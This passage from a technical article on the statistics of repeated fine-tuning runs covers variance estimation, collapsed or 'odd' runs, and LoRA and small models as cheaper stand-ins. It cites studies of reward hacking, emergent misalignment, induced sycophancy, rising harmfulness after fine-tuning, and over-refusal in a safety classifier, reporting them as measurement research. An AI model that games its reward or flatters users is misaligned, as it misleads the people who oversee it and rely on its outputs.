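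Even a planned internal pilot slightly increases the rate of false positives. If the first runs happen to lie close together, the team adds few others, and the estimate of the spread is still too low in the final test. If they happen to lie far apart, the team adds many runs, which bring the high estimate back down. The final estimate is therefore a little too low on average. Stein's two-stage procedure, which *Estimation after blinded sample size reassessment* describes as the starting point for later methods, also uses the variance in the first stage to set the size of the second. Its original form avoids the problem by using only that variance in the final test, but this makes the test much less sensitive when the pilot is small.

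### Adding runs in stages

A team can also re-estimate the spread more than once. Suppose it starts a comparison with four runs per arm and measures a pooled within-arm spread of 5 points. If that estimate is exact, six runs per arm are enough to detect a 10-point difference. If the team plans with the 80% upper limit of 7 points instead, it needs nine. After nine runs per arm, the team has 16 degrees of freedom instead of six, and the 95% interval for the spread has narrowed from 0.64–2.2 times the estimate to 0.74–1.5 times. The team can then decide whether to continue.

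The rules for adding runs matter because researchers may be tempted to continue until the result looks significant. According to ICH's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft guideline from an international body that sets standards for drug trials, changing the sample size based on the estimated effect and then using an ordinary test can more than double the rate of false positives. Changing it based on the estimated standard deviation is much safer, and ordinary tests are sometimes acceptable afterwards. ICH still asks researchers to fix the rule and the minimum and maximum sample sizes in advance, and to calculate the standard deviation without knowing which patients received which treatment.

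A simple script can calculate the spread within each arm and report only the pooled value, so that the team doesn't see which recipe is ahead. Computing the variance of all the runs together would also hide this, but it would mix the difference between recipes into the spread. With four runs per arm, a true spread of 4 points and a 10-point difference between the recipes, the combined spread would be about 6.7 points.

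A team that also wants to stop early for a clear result needs a stricter threshold at each interim analysis. Hemming, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Interim data monitoring in cluster randomised trials*, describe the Haybittle–Peto rule, which requires a p-value below about 0.001 at an interim analysis and leaves the final test almost unchanged. They caution that nobody has validated it for cluster trials. With four runs per arm, the rule requires a difference of about six standard errors, which is 34 points if the run-to-run spread is 8 points, so only a very large effect would end the experiment early.

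Hemming and colleagues doubt that re-estimation is always worthwhile in cluster trials. The spread between clusters is still very uncertain halfway through, and researchers may be unable to recruit more hospitals or unwilling to shrink a trial that looks too large. Their example is a trial of treatment for bleeding after childbirth in 80 health facilities, where the plan was to check the trial's assumptions after half the births. A fine-tuning team faces smaller practical obstacles because it can add a run whenever it has the compute, but its first estimate may rest on six or eight runs instead of 80 facilities.

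## When a few runs behave very differently from the rest

The pilot intervals for τ assume that the runs' scores follow a single bell curve. With some recipes, most runs score about the same, but a few fail or learn something else. The standard deviation then describes neither group, so it is more useful to estimate the fraction of odd runs and how each group behaves.

Suppose the team in the running example switches to a recipe with two kinds of run. Ordinary runs show the unwanted behaviour in 10% of outputs and odd runs in 60%. If a fraction q of runs are odd, then in percentage points

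average = 10 + 50q

τ = 50√(q(1 − q))

With q = 10%, the average is 15% and τ is 15 points, although no run has a rate near 15%. A recipe with half its runs at 0% and half at 30% would have the same average and τ, but it would never produce a model that misbehaves in most of its outputs.

A small pilot will usually miss the odd runs. A pilot of three runs, for example, has a 73% chance of including none. Its scores would then differ only by sampling noise. With 200 samples per run, the 95% interval for τ would typically extend to about 13 points, short of the true 15. With 2,000 samples per run, it would extend to only about 4 points, so the extra samples would make the wrong answer look more certain.

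The estimate of the average has the same problem. There is a 39% chance that all nine runs are ordinary. In that case, with 222 samples per run, the usual 95% interval for the recipe's average would be about 8.5% to 11.5%, which excludes the true 15%.

### How many runs it takes to find an odd one

If each run independently has a chance q of being odd, then

chance that k runs include at least one odd run = 1 − (1 − q)^k

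When all k runs turn out ordinary, the experimenter can still put an upper limit on q. The 95% limit is the value at which a clean result would have a probability of only 5%, so (1 − q)^k = 0.05 and

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/k)

| Runs | Chance of at least one odd run if q is 10% | 95% upper limit on q if every run is ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 63% |
| 5 | 41% | 45% |
| 9 | 61% | 28% |
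| 22 | 90% | 13% |
| 29 | 95% | 10% |
| 59 | 99.8% | 5% |

Three clean runs don't rule out a recipe that fails more than half the time. If only 1% of runs are odd, a 95% chance of seeing at least one requires 299 runs.

Finding an odd run still leaves q very uncertain. One odd run among nine gives a 95% interval from 0.3% to 48%.

### Dividing the budget when the target is q

To estimate q, the team needs only enough samples from each run to tell which kind it is. With rates of 10% and 60%, 30 samples are plenty. Calling a run odd when at least 10 of its 30 outputs show the behaviour will misclassify fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs of either kind. The 30 samples take 0.3 GPU-hours, compared with 20 GPU-hours for training.

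The rest of the budget should go to runs. A budget of 200 GPU-hours still covers nine runs, but it now leaves about 17 GPU-hours, enough for 1,700 more samples. The team can use these to recheck borderline runs or to study what an odd run does. Rechecking is worthwhile if ordinary runs vary, because an ordinary run with a true rate of 20% would reach the cut-off of 10 about 6% of the time, and 100 more samples from it take only one GPU-hour.

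The two targets lead to very different plans after a clean pilot. If three similar scores lead the team to estimate τ at 1 point, the formula for n* gives five runs with 2,000 samples each. When q is 10%, five runs have a 41% chance of including at least one odd run, compared with 61% for nine runs. The team needs 22 runs and about 447 GPU-hours for a 90% chance, or 29 runs and about 589 GPU-hours for a 95% chance.

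Comparing the fraction of odd runs between two recipes takes far more runs. A team needs about 62 runs per recipe, or roughly 2,500 GPU-hours in the running example, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 10% and 30%.

### Hundreds of BERT runs

BERT is small enough for researchers to fine-tune it hundreds of times and see whether the runs fall into distinct groups. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) combined 25 sets of initial weights for the final layer with 25 data orders, giving 625 runs on each of three small datasets. They did 225 runs on a fourth, larger dataset. The final layer holds only 0.0006% of the model's weights.

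On the three small datasets, some runs diverged and scored about as well as a model that always gives the most common answer. For two of these datasets, the distribution of scores had two clear peaks. The standard deviation was 6.9 points on one of them, RTE, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, compared with 0.28 points on the large dataset of film-review sentences.

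Failed runs are harder to notice when they pass the main test. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. Every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on new examples similar to the training data. The researchers then tested the runs on sentence pairs designed to catch a model that relies on shared words. On pairs with subject and object swapped, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, with a mean of 19% and a standard deviation of 17 points. A bell curve with that mean and standard deviation would put 13% of runs below zero, which is impossible, so it does not fit these scores.

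The scores on those pairs varied widely, but later work found that the models fall into two groups. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), splitting the 100 models by their score on this kind of pair gives almost the same two groups as splitting them by where their weights lie. One group uses sentence structure and the other mostly matches words, and each occupies a separate low-error region of the space of possible weights. All 100 models would still have looked alike with more samples from the ordinary test, so a team can count odd runs only if its evaluation includes prompts on which they behave differently.

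### Collapsed runs in current language models

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-2, a 7-billion-parameter model, to label restaurant and business reviews as positive or negative. When 40% of the training labels were flipped, the main run scored 85.1% on 1,000 test reviews. Three more runs with different seeds scored 95.7%, 83.5% and 27.2%. With correct labels, the same three seeds scored between 94.0% and 94.5%.

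The four runs with flipped labels average 73% with a standard deviation of 31 points, but no run scored within 10 points of that average. One run was unharmed, two lost about 10 points and one collapsed, so they don't divide into two kinds either. With one collapse in four runs, the 95% interval for q is 0.6% to 81%. The study attributes the differences to a noise level close to a critical threshold, where changing the seed can determine whether training succeeds or fails. That would also help explain why, in its single-seed results, Llama-2 did better with 30% of labels flipped than with 20%.

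In *Below the Noise Floor*, Sumit, Ul Haque and Sadeque (2026) found that some runs collapsed during knowledge distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model had to choose the right software function for a user's request. They tried several distillation methods with three to six seeds each and called a run collapsed if its accuracy fell below 55%. Three methods had collapsed runs, at rates of one in five, two in five and one in three.

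The number of collapsed runs depends on the cut-off. The five runs of the method with two collapses scored 31.5%, 48.7%, 62.2%, 81.1% and 82.0%, so a cut-off of 65% would have counted three collapses. The collapsed runs also failed in different ways. Some chose the wrong function, while one wrote out its reasoning but stopped before naming any function, so its accuracy was 0.9%. Reading a few outputs distinguishes these failures, which the score alone would not.

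Sumit and colleagues single out two methods as stable because none of their four seeds collapsed. But four runs without a collapse are consistent with a collapse rate as high as 53%, and the difference between none in four and two in five could easily be due to chance (p = 0.44).

Similar cases occur in reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs. *When Does Closed-Loop Curriculum Adaptation Help GRPO?* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the number puzzle Countdown with GRPO, a method that compares several answers to the same prompt. Two of the four seeds ended at 7.7% accuracy and the other two at 43% to 47%. The paper warns about the resulting mean of 26.4%. With the same seeds, two versions that adjusted puzzle difficulty during training never fell below 19%. This is promising, but the difference between no collapses in eight runs and two in four could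 still be due to chance (p = 0.09).

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained 8-billion-parameter agents with an added objective of predicting what they would observe next. Two of the three seeds became stuck in failure, while the third gave the best result of all the study's runs that used this prediction signal. A single run could have made the method look like a failure or a success, depending on the seed.

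Some runs that seem different in kind may only be ahead of the others. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, studied *reward hacking*, in which a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the task instead of solving it. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to program, with ten runs of each of eight recipes, and recorded the step at which at least half of the outputs were hacks. This step varied so much that the median of five runs differed from the median of the other five by 24% on average. If training ended near the typical step, some runs would be mostly hacking and others would not, although a little more training might make them all mostly hack. The value of q therefore applies only to a particular length of training.

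Runs with different seeds sometimes differ only in degree. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned models five times per setting, and harmfulness rose every time. In the most extreme case, the harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. An average and a standard deviation summarize differences like these reasonably well, although five runs could easily miss a rare exception.

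### Stopping failing runs early

An experimenter who recognises a failed run before it ends can stop it and save the remaining compute. If failures are recognisable after a fraction f of training, then

average training cost per run = c_run × (1 − q(1 − f))

On one of Dodge and colleagues' datasets, diverged runs were recognisable halfway through the first of three passes through the data, so f is 1/6. At q = 10%, stopping failed runs at that point would reduce the average compute per run in the running example from 20 GPU-hours to 18.3. If half of the runs failed, the average would be 11.7. Early stopping saves the most compute for recipes that fail often, and little when the team is searching for rare failures.

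Dodge and colleagues proposed a more aggressive rule for finding the best model, which is to start many runs, evaluate them partway through and finish only the most promising. With compute for 20 full runs on one dataset, the best plan was to start 41, stop 30 of them after 30% of training and finish the other 11. This gave small but fairly consistent improvements in the best model found.

A team that wants to know q could go further and stop every run once its kind is clear. If that happened 30% of the way through training, each run would need 6.3 GPU-hours, including 30 samples. The budget would then cover 31 runs instead of nine and give a 96% chance of finding at least one odd run at q = 10%.

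The risk is that a run may still look ordinary at that point. In five of the seven cases where Schreiber and Goldstein found emergent misalignment, the last checkpoint without a significant effect came at step 12 of 40 or later, so a test at 30% of training would have missed them.

Training measures can be misleading too. In *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026), five of eight world-model runs with identical code collapsed while their error on validation data kept falling. World models learn to predict an environment so that an agent can plan in it. One seed collapsed on one type of graphics processor but not on another, so repeating the seed did not guarantee the same outcome.

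Better warning signs may exist for particular failures. Wang's rule for agents rewarded for accurate predictions gave warning of three collapses 13 to 73 steps in advance, with at most one false alarm among eleven healthy runs. A team that relies on such a rule should let some flagged runs finish, because otherwise it can't know how many would have recovered.

### What happens when failed runs are left out

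Stopping a failed run doesn't weaken a claim about the recipe if the team still counts the run. If the team leaves it out, the claim applies only to runs that succeed. In the example with two kinds of runs, discarding the odd runs lowers the estimated average from 15% to 10% and the estimated spread from 15 points to almost nothing.

In the distillation study, leaving out collapsed runs would have reversed a ranking. The method with the 0.9% run has the lowest average, 57.1%, but without that run it would average about 85%, higher than the 82.6% for training without distillation. Sumit and colleagues kept the run in their average. If Kirouane and Petrocheilos had dismissed the one low run of their three as a failure, the measured spread would have fallen from 4.4 points to 0.1.

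Reporting only the best run causes a larger bias. Dodge and colleagues' best RTE model scored 77.3%, about 7 points above earlier published results for BERT with the same training method. They chose it from 625 runs using the same 277 examples they scored it on, so part of its lead is probably luck with those examples. Someone who trains BERT once should expect a much lower score.

A more informative report gives the fraction of runs of each kind and the average within each. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) did this for small networks trained to add long numbers, reporting the share of runs above 20% accuracy separately from the average accuracy of those runs. They also retrained a 0.5-billion-parameter language model 80 times after randomising its last layers, with multiple-choice questions making up 10% of the data. One group of runs scored near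 zero because the models never learned the answer format, and the other scored at least as well as guessing. The failures disappeared when multiple-choice questions made up more than 20% of the data, and also when a larger model was trained on the original mix. An overall average would not show whether such a change made failures rarer or improved the runs that already worked.

If a team replaces failed runs until it has enough successful ones, it should report how many it started. Nine successful runs can have the same average whether the team started nine or eighteen, but if it started eighteen, anyone repeating the recipe should expect to train about two models for each one that works.

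## LoRA runs as stand-ins for full fine-tuning

A team with enough compute for only one or two full fine-tuning runs may look for a *stand-in*, a type of run that takes less compute and that it can use to estimate how much full fine-tuning runs vary. LoRA is an obvious candidate because it trains far fewer weights. The team could train ten LoRA models with different seeds, measure how much they differ, and assume that fully fine-tuned models would differ by the same amount.

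### What a stand-in has to match

LoRA runs can stand in for full fine-tuning when a team divides a budget or plans how many runs a comparison needs, as long as the spread of scores across seeds is similar for both methods. LoRA's average score can be lower, and the seeds can rank in a different order. The spreads have to match more closely for planning a comparison than for dividing a budget.

The team could also use LoRA runs to correct its estimate of the full recipe's average. This requires LoRA and full fine-tuning scores to rise and fall together from seed to seed, because a matching spread alone is not enough.

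If the recipe of interest uses LoRA, neither condition matters, because a LoRA run with a new seed is a true repeat. Many studies of model behaviour use LoRA. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) used it to give models faults such as sycophancy, with five seeds for models of 7 to 20 billion parameters and one seed at 70 billion, where compute was limited. Such repeats can change a conclusion. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model with QLoRA. With the original seed, increasing the training set from 2,000 to 2,600 examples cut the error from 0.049 to 0.035. The averages over three new seeds stayed between 0.0397 and 0.0407 at all four training-set sizes tested, so the apparent benefit of more data came from the seed.

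A stand-in must also use much less compute than full fine-tuning, and LoRA saves more memory than time because the computation still passes through all the frozen weights. In *How Small Can You Go?*, Rathor and Azzam (2026) fine-tuned a 60-million-parameter model in 230 seconds with full fine-tuning and 187 seconds with one LoRA setting, which also cut peak memory by 31%. When they attached LoRA matrices to more parts of the model, training took 240 seconds, longer than full fine-tuning. LoRA saves much more compute when its lower memory use lets a model train on one graphics processor instead of several.

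### Why LoRA runs could differ less or more

LoRA replaces a weight matrix W with W + sBA, where A and B are two thin matrices and s is a scaling factor. The *rank* is the number of rows in A, and a higher rank means more trained weights. B usually starts at zero and A at random values, so every run starts out behaving exactly like the base model. The seed sets the starting values of A, the order of the data and, in some recipes, which parts of the network dropout randomly switches off during training. Full fine-tuning has no A or B, but its seed still sets the data order and the starting values of any new output layer.

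LoRA runs might differ from one another less than full fine-tuning runs do, because they adjust fewer weights and can only change the model in a limited number of directions. They might also differ more, because LoRA is sensitive to the learning rate and usually needs a higher one. In *LoRA's Second Descent Extends Beyond Parameter Parity* (2026), raising the learning rate about 40% above the best value at rank 128 sharply degraded the results, and doubling it made training diverge. Islam found that rsLoRA, the best of the compared methods at rank 8, fell to chance accuracy at rank 32 with the same learning rate, although its training loss still looked healthy. When the learning rate is close to the point where training fails, small differences in starting values or data order can have large effects.

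### Fifteen seeds of a prompt-safety classifier

Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) make the most careful comparison of LoRA and full fine-tuning in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*. They trained two 400-million-parameter Ettin models, pretrained on the same data, to label prompts as safe or unsafe. One was an encoder, which reads the whole prompt at once, and the other was a decoder, which reads from left to right and can generate text. Full fine-tuning updated 396 million weights, while LoRA at rank 16 trained about 8 million. They ran most combinations of model and method with 15 seeds.

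Every run used the same 29,095 training examples and the same 1,709 test prompts. The score was balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on safe prompts and its accuracy on unsafe prompts. Each trained model always gave the same answer to the same prompt, so there is no sampling noise to subtract, and the standard deviation across runs is τ for this list of prompts.

Alderete and colleagues first used learning rates from earlier research. The fully fine-tuned encoders averaged 84.63% with a standard deviation of 0.39 points, and the LoRA encoders averaged 82.57% with a standard deviation of 1.99 points. LoRA runs would therefore have overestimated the standard deviation of full fine-tuning by a factor of five (95% interval about 3 to 9, if the scores are normally distributed).

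Three seeds account for most of LoRA's extra spread relative to full fine-tuning. They scored 77.7%, 79.0% and 80.7%, while the other twelve scored between 81.9% and 84.6%. Without those three, LoRA's standard deviation would be about 0.8 points, still twice that of full fine-tuning. But nothing indicates that those runs were faulty, so they belong in the estimate.

The researchers then tried six learning rates for each method, with five seeds per rate, and scored the models on a separate set of prompts.

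| Learning rate, as a multiple of the original | LoRA: mean (SD) | Full fine-tuning: mean (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 86.3 (1.0) | 85.9 (0.6) |
| 1/4 | 86.9 (0.8) | 86.8 (0.4) |
| 1/2 | 86.2 (0.8) | 86.8 (0.4) |
| 1 | 83.6 (1.6) | 86.6 (0.6) |
| 2.5 | 80.5 (1.1) | 84.8 (0.7) |
| 5 | 68.0 (11.8) | 83.2 (1.4) |

The original learning rate was already too high for LoRA but not for full fine-tuning. Both methods did best at a quarter of their original rate, so the researchers trained 15 more encoders per method at those rates and scored them on the original test prompts. LoRA averaged 84.45% with a standard deviation of 0.65 points, and full fine-tuning averaged 84.07% with a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, so the fivefold difference in spread had almost disappeared. With 15 seeds per method, the 95% interval for the ratio of the spreads is about 0.6 to 1.9. The spreads may therefore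 still differ, but this is close enough for dividing a budget.

The decoder gave less extreme results. Alderete and colleagues trained it to answer in three formats and did not retune its full fine-tuning. They also tested every model on prompts unlike the training data. One test used adversarial rewrites of prompts, as in jailbreaks. Another measured over-refusal, the share of harmless but harmful-looking prompts that a model flagged as unsafe. Each cell below gives the standard deviation in points, first for LoRA and then for full fine-tuning, at the original learning rates.

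| Model and output | Ordinary test prompts | Jailbreak test | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, classification layer | 2.0 / 0.4 | 2.9 / 3.0 | 19.6 / 8.8 |
| Decoder, classification layer | 1.8 / 0.9 | 1.5 / 2.3 | 15.5 / 15.0 |
| Decoder, written verdict | 2.0 / 1.3 | 2.2 / 2.4 | 15.3 / 18.5 |
| Decoder, verdict and reason (9 seeds) | 1.3 / 1.5 | 3.4 / 3.7 | 14.5 / 12.9 |

LoRA is a better stand-in for full fine-tuning on the unfamiliar prompts than on the ordinary test. Including two further measures, the study makes 16 comparisons of run-to-run spread between the two methods. The spreads are within a factor of two of each other in 12 comparisons and within a factor of 2.4 in all 16. Spread depends far more on the measure than on the method. Over-refusal varied by 9 to 20 points from run to run, while accuracy on ordinary prompts varied by 2 points or less, so a team interested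 in over-refusal has to score its stand-in runs on over-refusal.

### What a fivefold error does to a plan

A fivefold overestimate of τ makes n* about five times too small. Suppose the full recipe's true spread in the running example is 1 point, but the team estimates 5 points from LoRA runs. The calculated n* falls from about 1,790 to 355, and the team trains eight models with 500 samples each instead of five with 2,000. The standard error rises from 0.60 points to 0.72, which is tolerable.

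The number of runs in a comparison depends on τ², so the same mistake can make it 25 times too large. For an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference, the formula Verma uses gives 4 runs per arm when the spread is 1 point and 98 when it is 5 points. Training would take 3,920 GPU-hours instead of 160, and the team would probably give up on an experiment that fits its compute budget. If sampling noise makes up part of the variance between scores, the factor is smaller than 25, because that part doesn't change with τ.

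A stand-in that varies too little leads the team to train too few models, and that mistake is harder to notice.

### Other tasks show errors in both directions

In *Revisiting Parameter-Efficient Tuning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on 12 tasks with 10 or 20 seeds per method. They searched for a good learning rate for each method, so a badly chosen rate is a less likely explanation for differences in spread here. Neither method showed any spread on two tasks. Of the other ten, LoRA had the larger standard deviation on seven and the smaller one on three. On those ten tasks, LoRA's standard deviation was 0.4 to 5.8 times that of full fine-tuning. The two differed by more than a factor of two on six tasks, which would rarely happen by chance with this many runs.

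The direction of the error can change even within one task. Chen and colleagues repeated some tasks with smaller training sets. In QNLI, the model judges whether a sentence answers a question, and in MNLI, whether one sentence implies another. The table gives standard deviations in points.

| Training examples | QNLI, full fine-tuning | QNLI, LoRA | MNLI, full fine-tuning | MNLI, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
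| 500 | 6.5 | 0.7 | 6.2 | 2.6 |
| 5,000 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| 50,000 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.41 | 0.11 |
| Standard training set | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

A team that used LoRA runs to estimate the spread of full fine-tuning on QNLI would underestimate it by a factor of nine with 500 training examples, and would plan less than an eightieth of the runs it needed. With the standard training set, the team would overestimate the spread by a factor of nearly six. Because the error changes direction, no single correction factor can convert LoRA's spread into that of full fine-tuning.

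In some comparisons, full fine-tuning and LoRA vary nearly equally across seeds. *LoRA-Diffusion* (2026) reports a standard deviation over five seeds of 0.38 points for full fine-tuning and 0.32 for ordinary LoRA on a film-review task.

### Does the rank matter?

If LoRA's spread changed steadily with rank, a team could choose a high rank to get closer to full fine-tuning. Rathor and Azzam's results seem to support this. They trained T5-small to turn questions into SQL database queries, with three seeds per setting, and counted the queries that exactly matched the reference answer.

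| Setting | Mean accuracy (%) | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 2 | 31.3 | 6.3 |
| LoRA, rank 4 | 41.1 | 4.1 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 49.1 | 4.2 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 55.7 | 3.6 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 58.9 | 1.3 |
| Full fine-tuning | 70.3 | 0.8 |

Rathor and Azzam suggest that low ranks are more sensitive to their starting values. But with three seeds per setting, only rank 2 differs significantly from full fine-tuning, with a variance 69 times as large. In Islam's experiment, a ratio of that size disappeared after three more seeds. The study covers one small model and 500 test questions. Every setting used the same learning rate and three passes through the data, so the low-rank models may have been further from finishing their training. Chen and colleagues found that the spread between runs first rises and then falls as training continues, so stopping all the ranks at the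 same point could produce the trend across ranks by itself.

Other studies don't show the trend. On one of Chen and colleagues' tasks, 20 LoRA runs at each of ranks 8, 16 and 32 had standard deviations of 9.1, 9.0 and 9.2 points. *A Fine-Grained Analysis of the LoRA Fine-Tuning Landscape* (2026) repeated MNLI training three times at each of four ranks from 4 to 256, and the standard deviations stayed between 0.07 and 0.14 points without consistently rising or falling with rank.

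The learning rate is the more promising setting to adjust. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) compared ten forms of LoRA on a Qwen3 model and found that they needed different learning rates, but that their best accuracies were within 0.84 points of one another. Searching separately for the stand-in's learning rate takes extra compute. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) found that, with one choice of starting values and scaling, the best rate for LoRA was close to the best rate for full fine-tuning in most of the models tested, so one search could serve both. The spread of results across runs could still differ between the two methods, even if their best learning rates match.

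### Larger models and behavioural measures

The two comparisons with at least nine runs per method use models of 400 million parameters or fewer. Evidence from larger models is mostly about average performance. *LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that LoRA matches full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning even at low rank, but performs worse when it adapts only the attention layers. Adapting every layer therefore makes LoRA a more sensible stand-in, but two methods with the same average can still differ greatly in how much their results vary between runs.

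The same gap appears in *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, the study of flipped training labels in which one of four Llama-2 runs collapsed. Those runs used QLoRA. To check that the method was not responsible for its findings, the paper trained the much smaller GPT-2 with both full fine-tuning and LoRA on data with 40% of labels flipped. Accuracy was 75.5% with full fine-tuning and 73.9% with LoRA. This result is little evidence about whether full fine-tuning of Llama-2 would collapse as often.

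The over-refusal results are the most relevant to behaviour, but they come from small classifiers rather than conversational models. Studies of misbehaviour in larger models often use only LoRA, so they provide true repeats of LoRA recipes but no comparison with full fine-tuning.

A team can't easily check with its own runs whether LoRA and full fine-tuning produce the same spread. If it trained 15 LoRA models and three fully fine-tuned ones, the 95% interval for the ratio of the LoRA standard deviation to the full fine-tuning one would run from about 0.16 to 2.2 times the estimated ratio. Narrowing that interval takes more full runs, and with enough of them the team could measure τ directly, without LoRA.

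### Correcting an estimate seed by seed

The more ambitious use of LoRA runs is as a *control variate*, a cheap quantity that moves with an expensive one and so can correct for its luck. The team trains k fully fine-tuned models, then LoRA models with the same k seeds, then more LoRA models with new seeds, for m LoRA models in total. If the first k seeds gave LoRA unusually high scores, they probably flattered full fine-tuning too, so the team lowers its estimate:

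corrected average = full average − β × (LoRA average on the k seeds − LoRA average on all m seeds)

With the best choice of β, the variance from run-to-run differences is

(τ²/k) × [1 − ρ²(1 − k/m)]

where ρ is the correlation between the true scores of a LoRA run and a full run with the same seed. At ρ = 0.9, with unlimited LoRA runs, the variance falls to 19% of its original value, and nine full runs are worth as much as 47.

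On the encoder at the original learning rates, Alderete and colleagues found a correlation of −0.36 between LoRA and full fine-tuning scores across seeds. The 95% interval is roughly −0.74 to 0.19. Both methods used the same data order for each seed, which should have made their scores more likely to agree. Yet the seed that gave LoRA its worst score, 77.7%, gave full fine-tuning its best, 85.2%. Without the three seeds where LoRA scored low, the correlation is about 0.08, so the seeds probably have no consistent effect across the two methods.

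The correlation is too weak, though its negative sign is not a problem because β can be negative. Even if −0.36 were exact, unlimited LoRA runs would cut the variance by only 13%, making nine full runs about as precise as ten. The team would also have to estimate β from those nine pairs of runs, and the added error would cancel the gain. Even if β were known, LoRA runs would reduce the variance more than spending the same compute on full runs only if each took less than about 3.5% of the compute of a full run. For a LoRA run that takes a quarter of the compute, the correlation would have to exceed 0.8 in magnitude.

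In Rathor and Azzam's scores, by contrast, one seed gave the highest accuracy at all five LoRA ranks and with full fine-tuning. But with three seeds, two unrelated recipes would share a best seed one time in three, so this is weak evidence of a useful correlation.

A fixed seed does not guarantee the same result from the same LoRA recipe. When Alderete and colleagues retrained one LoRA encoder with its original seed, 132 of its 1,709 predictions changed, because their software did not repeat the arithmetic exactly. This matters for studies that rely on shared seeds to remove chance. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) trained eight models once on each of 13 datasets that cause emergent misalignment. For 12 of the datasets, it also trained a control with the same seed on harmless answers to the same prompts. According to the paper, training randomness therefore cannot explain a difference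 between a model and its control. That would be true only if the random choices had the same effect on both models, and one run of each can't show that they did.

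## Small models as stand-ins for large ones

A smaller model trained with the same recipe may also serve as a stand-in. A team that can train only one or two large models may be able to train dozens of small ones, measure how much they differ from one another, and use that figure for the large model. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, a reinforcement-learning run took about 600 GPU-hours for a 7-billion-parameter model and about 11,300 for a 32-billion-parameter one, so the compute for one large run would cover 18 small ones.

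Small models are unlikely to work as control variates, which would correct an estimate seed by seed. Zhao and colleagues point out that a seed's initial weights at one model size have no meaningful relation to its initial weights at another. Models of two sizes can still share a data order, but in *The FID Lottery*, changing only the data order produced about half of the full standard deviation between runs, or a quarter of the variance. Even if a data order had exactly the same effect at both sizes, the correlation between their scores would be only about 0.25. It is therefore more useful to ask whether the spread between runs is the same at both sizes.

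Small models might serve as stand-ins for large ones because models with the same recipe learn from the same data, minimise the same loss and are scored on the same test. If random choices in training disturb the score in proportion to its level, the *relative spread* (τ divided by the average score) will be about the same at every size.

The main objection is that size changes what a model can do. If a small model never shows a behaviour, every run scores zero and τ is zero, whatever happens in larger models. Emergent misalignment, for example, appeared consistently only in the largest models that Schreiber and Goldstein tested.

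### Four sizes of image generator

*The FID Lottery* contains the largest set of repeated runs at several sizes. It covers four sizes of the image generator SiT, each trained for 2 million steps with 19 to 25 seeds and scored every 100,000 steps from step 200,000. Across the 76 combinations of size and checkpoint, the relative spread ranged from 0.74% to 2.06%, with a median of 1.30%.

| Model, smallest first | Runs | Mean FID at 2 million steps | Standard deviation | Relative spread | Relative spread at 200,000 steps |
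|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiT-S | 19 | 41.1 | 0.31 | 0.74% | 1.06% |
| SiT-B | 20 | 23.3 | 0.29 | 1.24% | 1.05% |
| SiT-L | 24 | 14.8 | 0.25 | 1.72% | 1.48% |
| SiT-XL | 25 | 14.5 | 0.20 | 1.42% | 1.61% |

Using SiT-S to predict the final relative spread of SiT-XL would underestimate it by a factor of 1.9 (95% interval about 1.2 to 3.0, if scores are normally distributed). That error is small enough for dividing a budget, but a comparison planned from the SiT-S estimate would need 3.7 times as many runs as planned. SiT-B would have given nearly the right spread, whereas extending the trend from the three smaller models gives an inaccurate prediction of about 2.2% for SiT-XL.

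At the end of training, the plain standard deviation differed between model sizes by a factor of 1.5 and the relative spread by a factor of 2.3. At 200,000 steps, the relative spread was slightly more consistent between sizes. The relative spread is therefore not clearly better for extrapolating from one model size to another, and the results support a rough match between sizes more than a constant relative spread.

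The cause of this stability may also be specific to image generators. SiT's training method adds fresh random noise at every step, and *The FID Lottery* argues that neither longer training nor a larger network averages it away. This noise alone produced 77% of the full standard deviation between runs. Fine-tuning a language model usually involves no similar noise apart from dropout, so it is not safe to assume a 1 to 2% spread there. The paper leaves open whether anything that takes less compute than retraining with many seeds can predict the spread, and it calls any conclusion about production-scale models an extrapolation.

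The narrow range also excludes some failures. In a separate test, three of ten SiT-S runs and one of ten SiT-XL runs diverged at the highest learning rate. With so few runs, the two sizes could easily have the same failure rate (p = 0.58), but a team relying on the 1 to 2% figure would have had no warning of divergence at either size.

### Accuracy and prediction error in language models

Average accuracy can vary across training runs by about the same amount in small and large language models. In *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) pretrained BERT at five sizes, from 4 layers to 24, with ten seeds per size. They fine-tuned each pretrained model five times on tasks such as MNLI. The largest models were about 10 points more accurate on MNLI than the smallest, but the standard deviation across the 50 runs at each size was always 0.2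 or 0.3 points.

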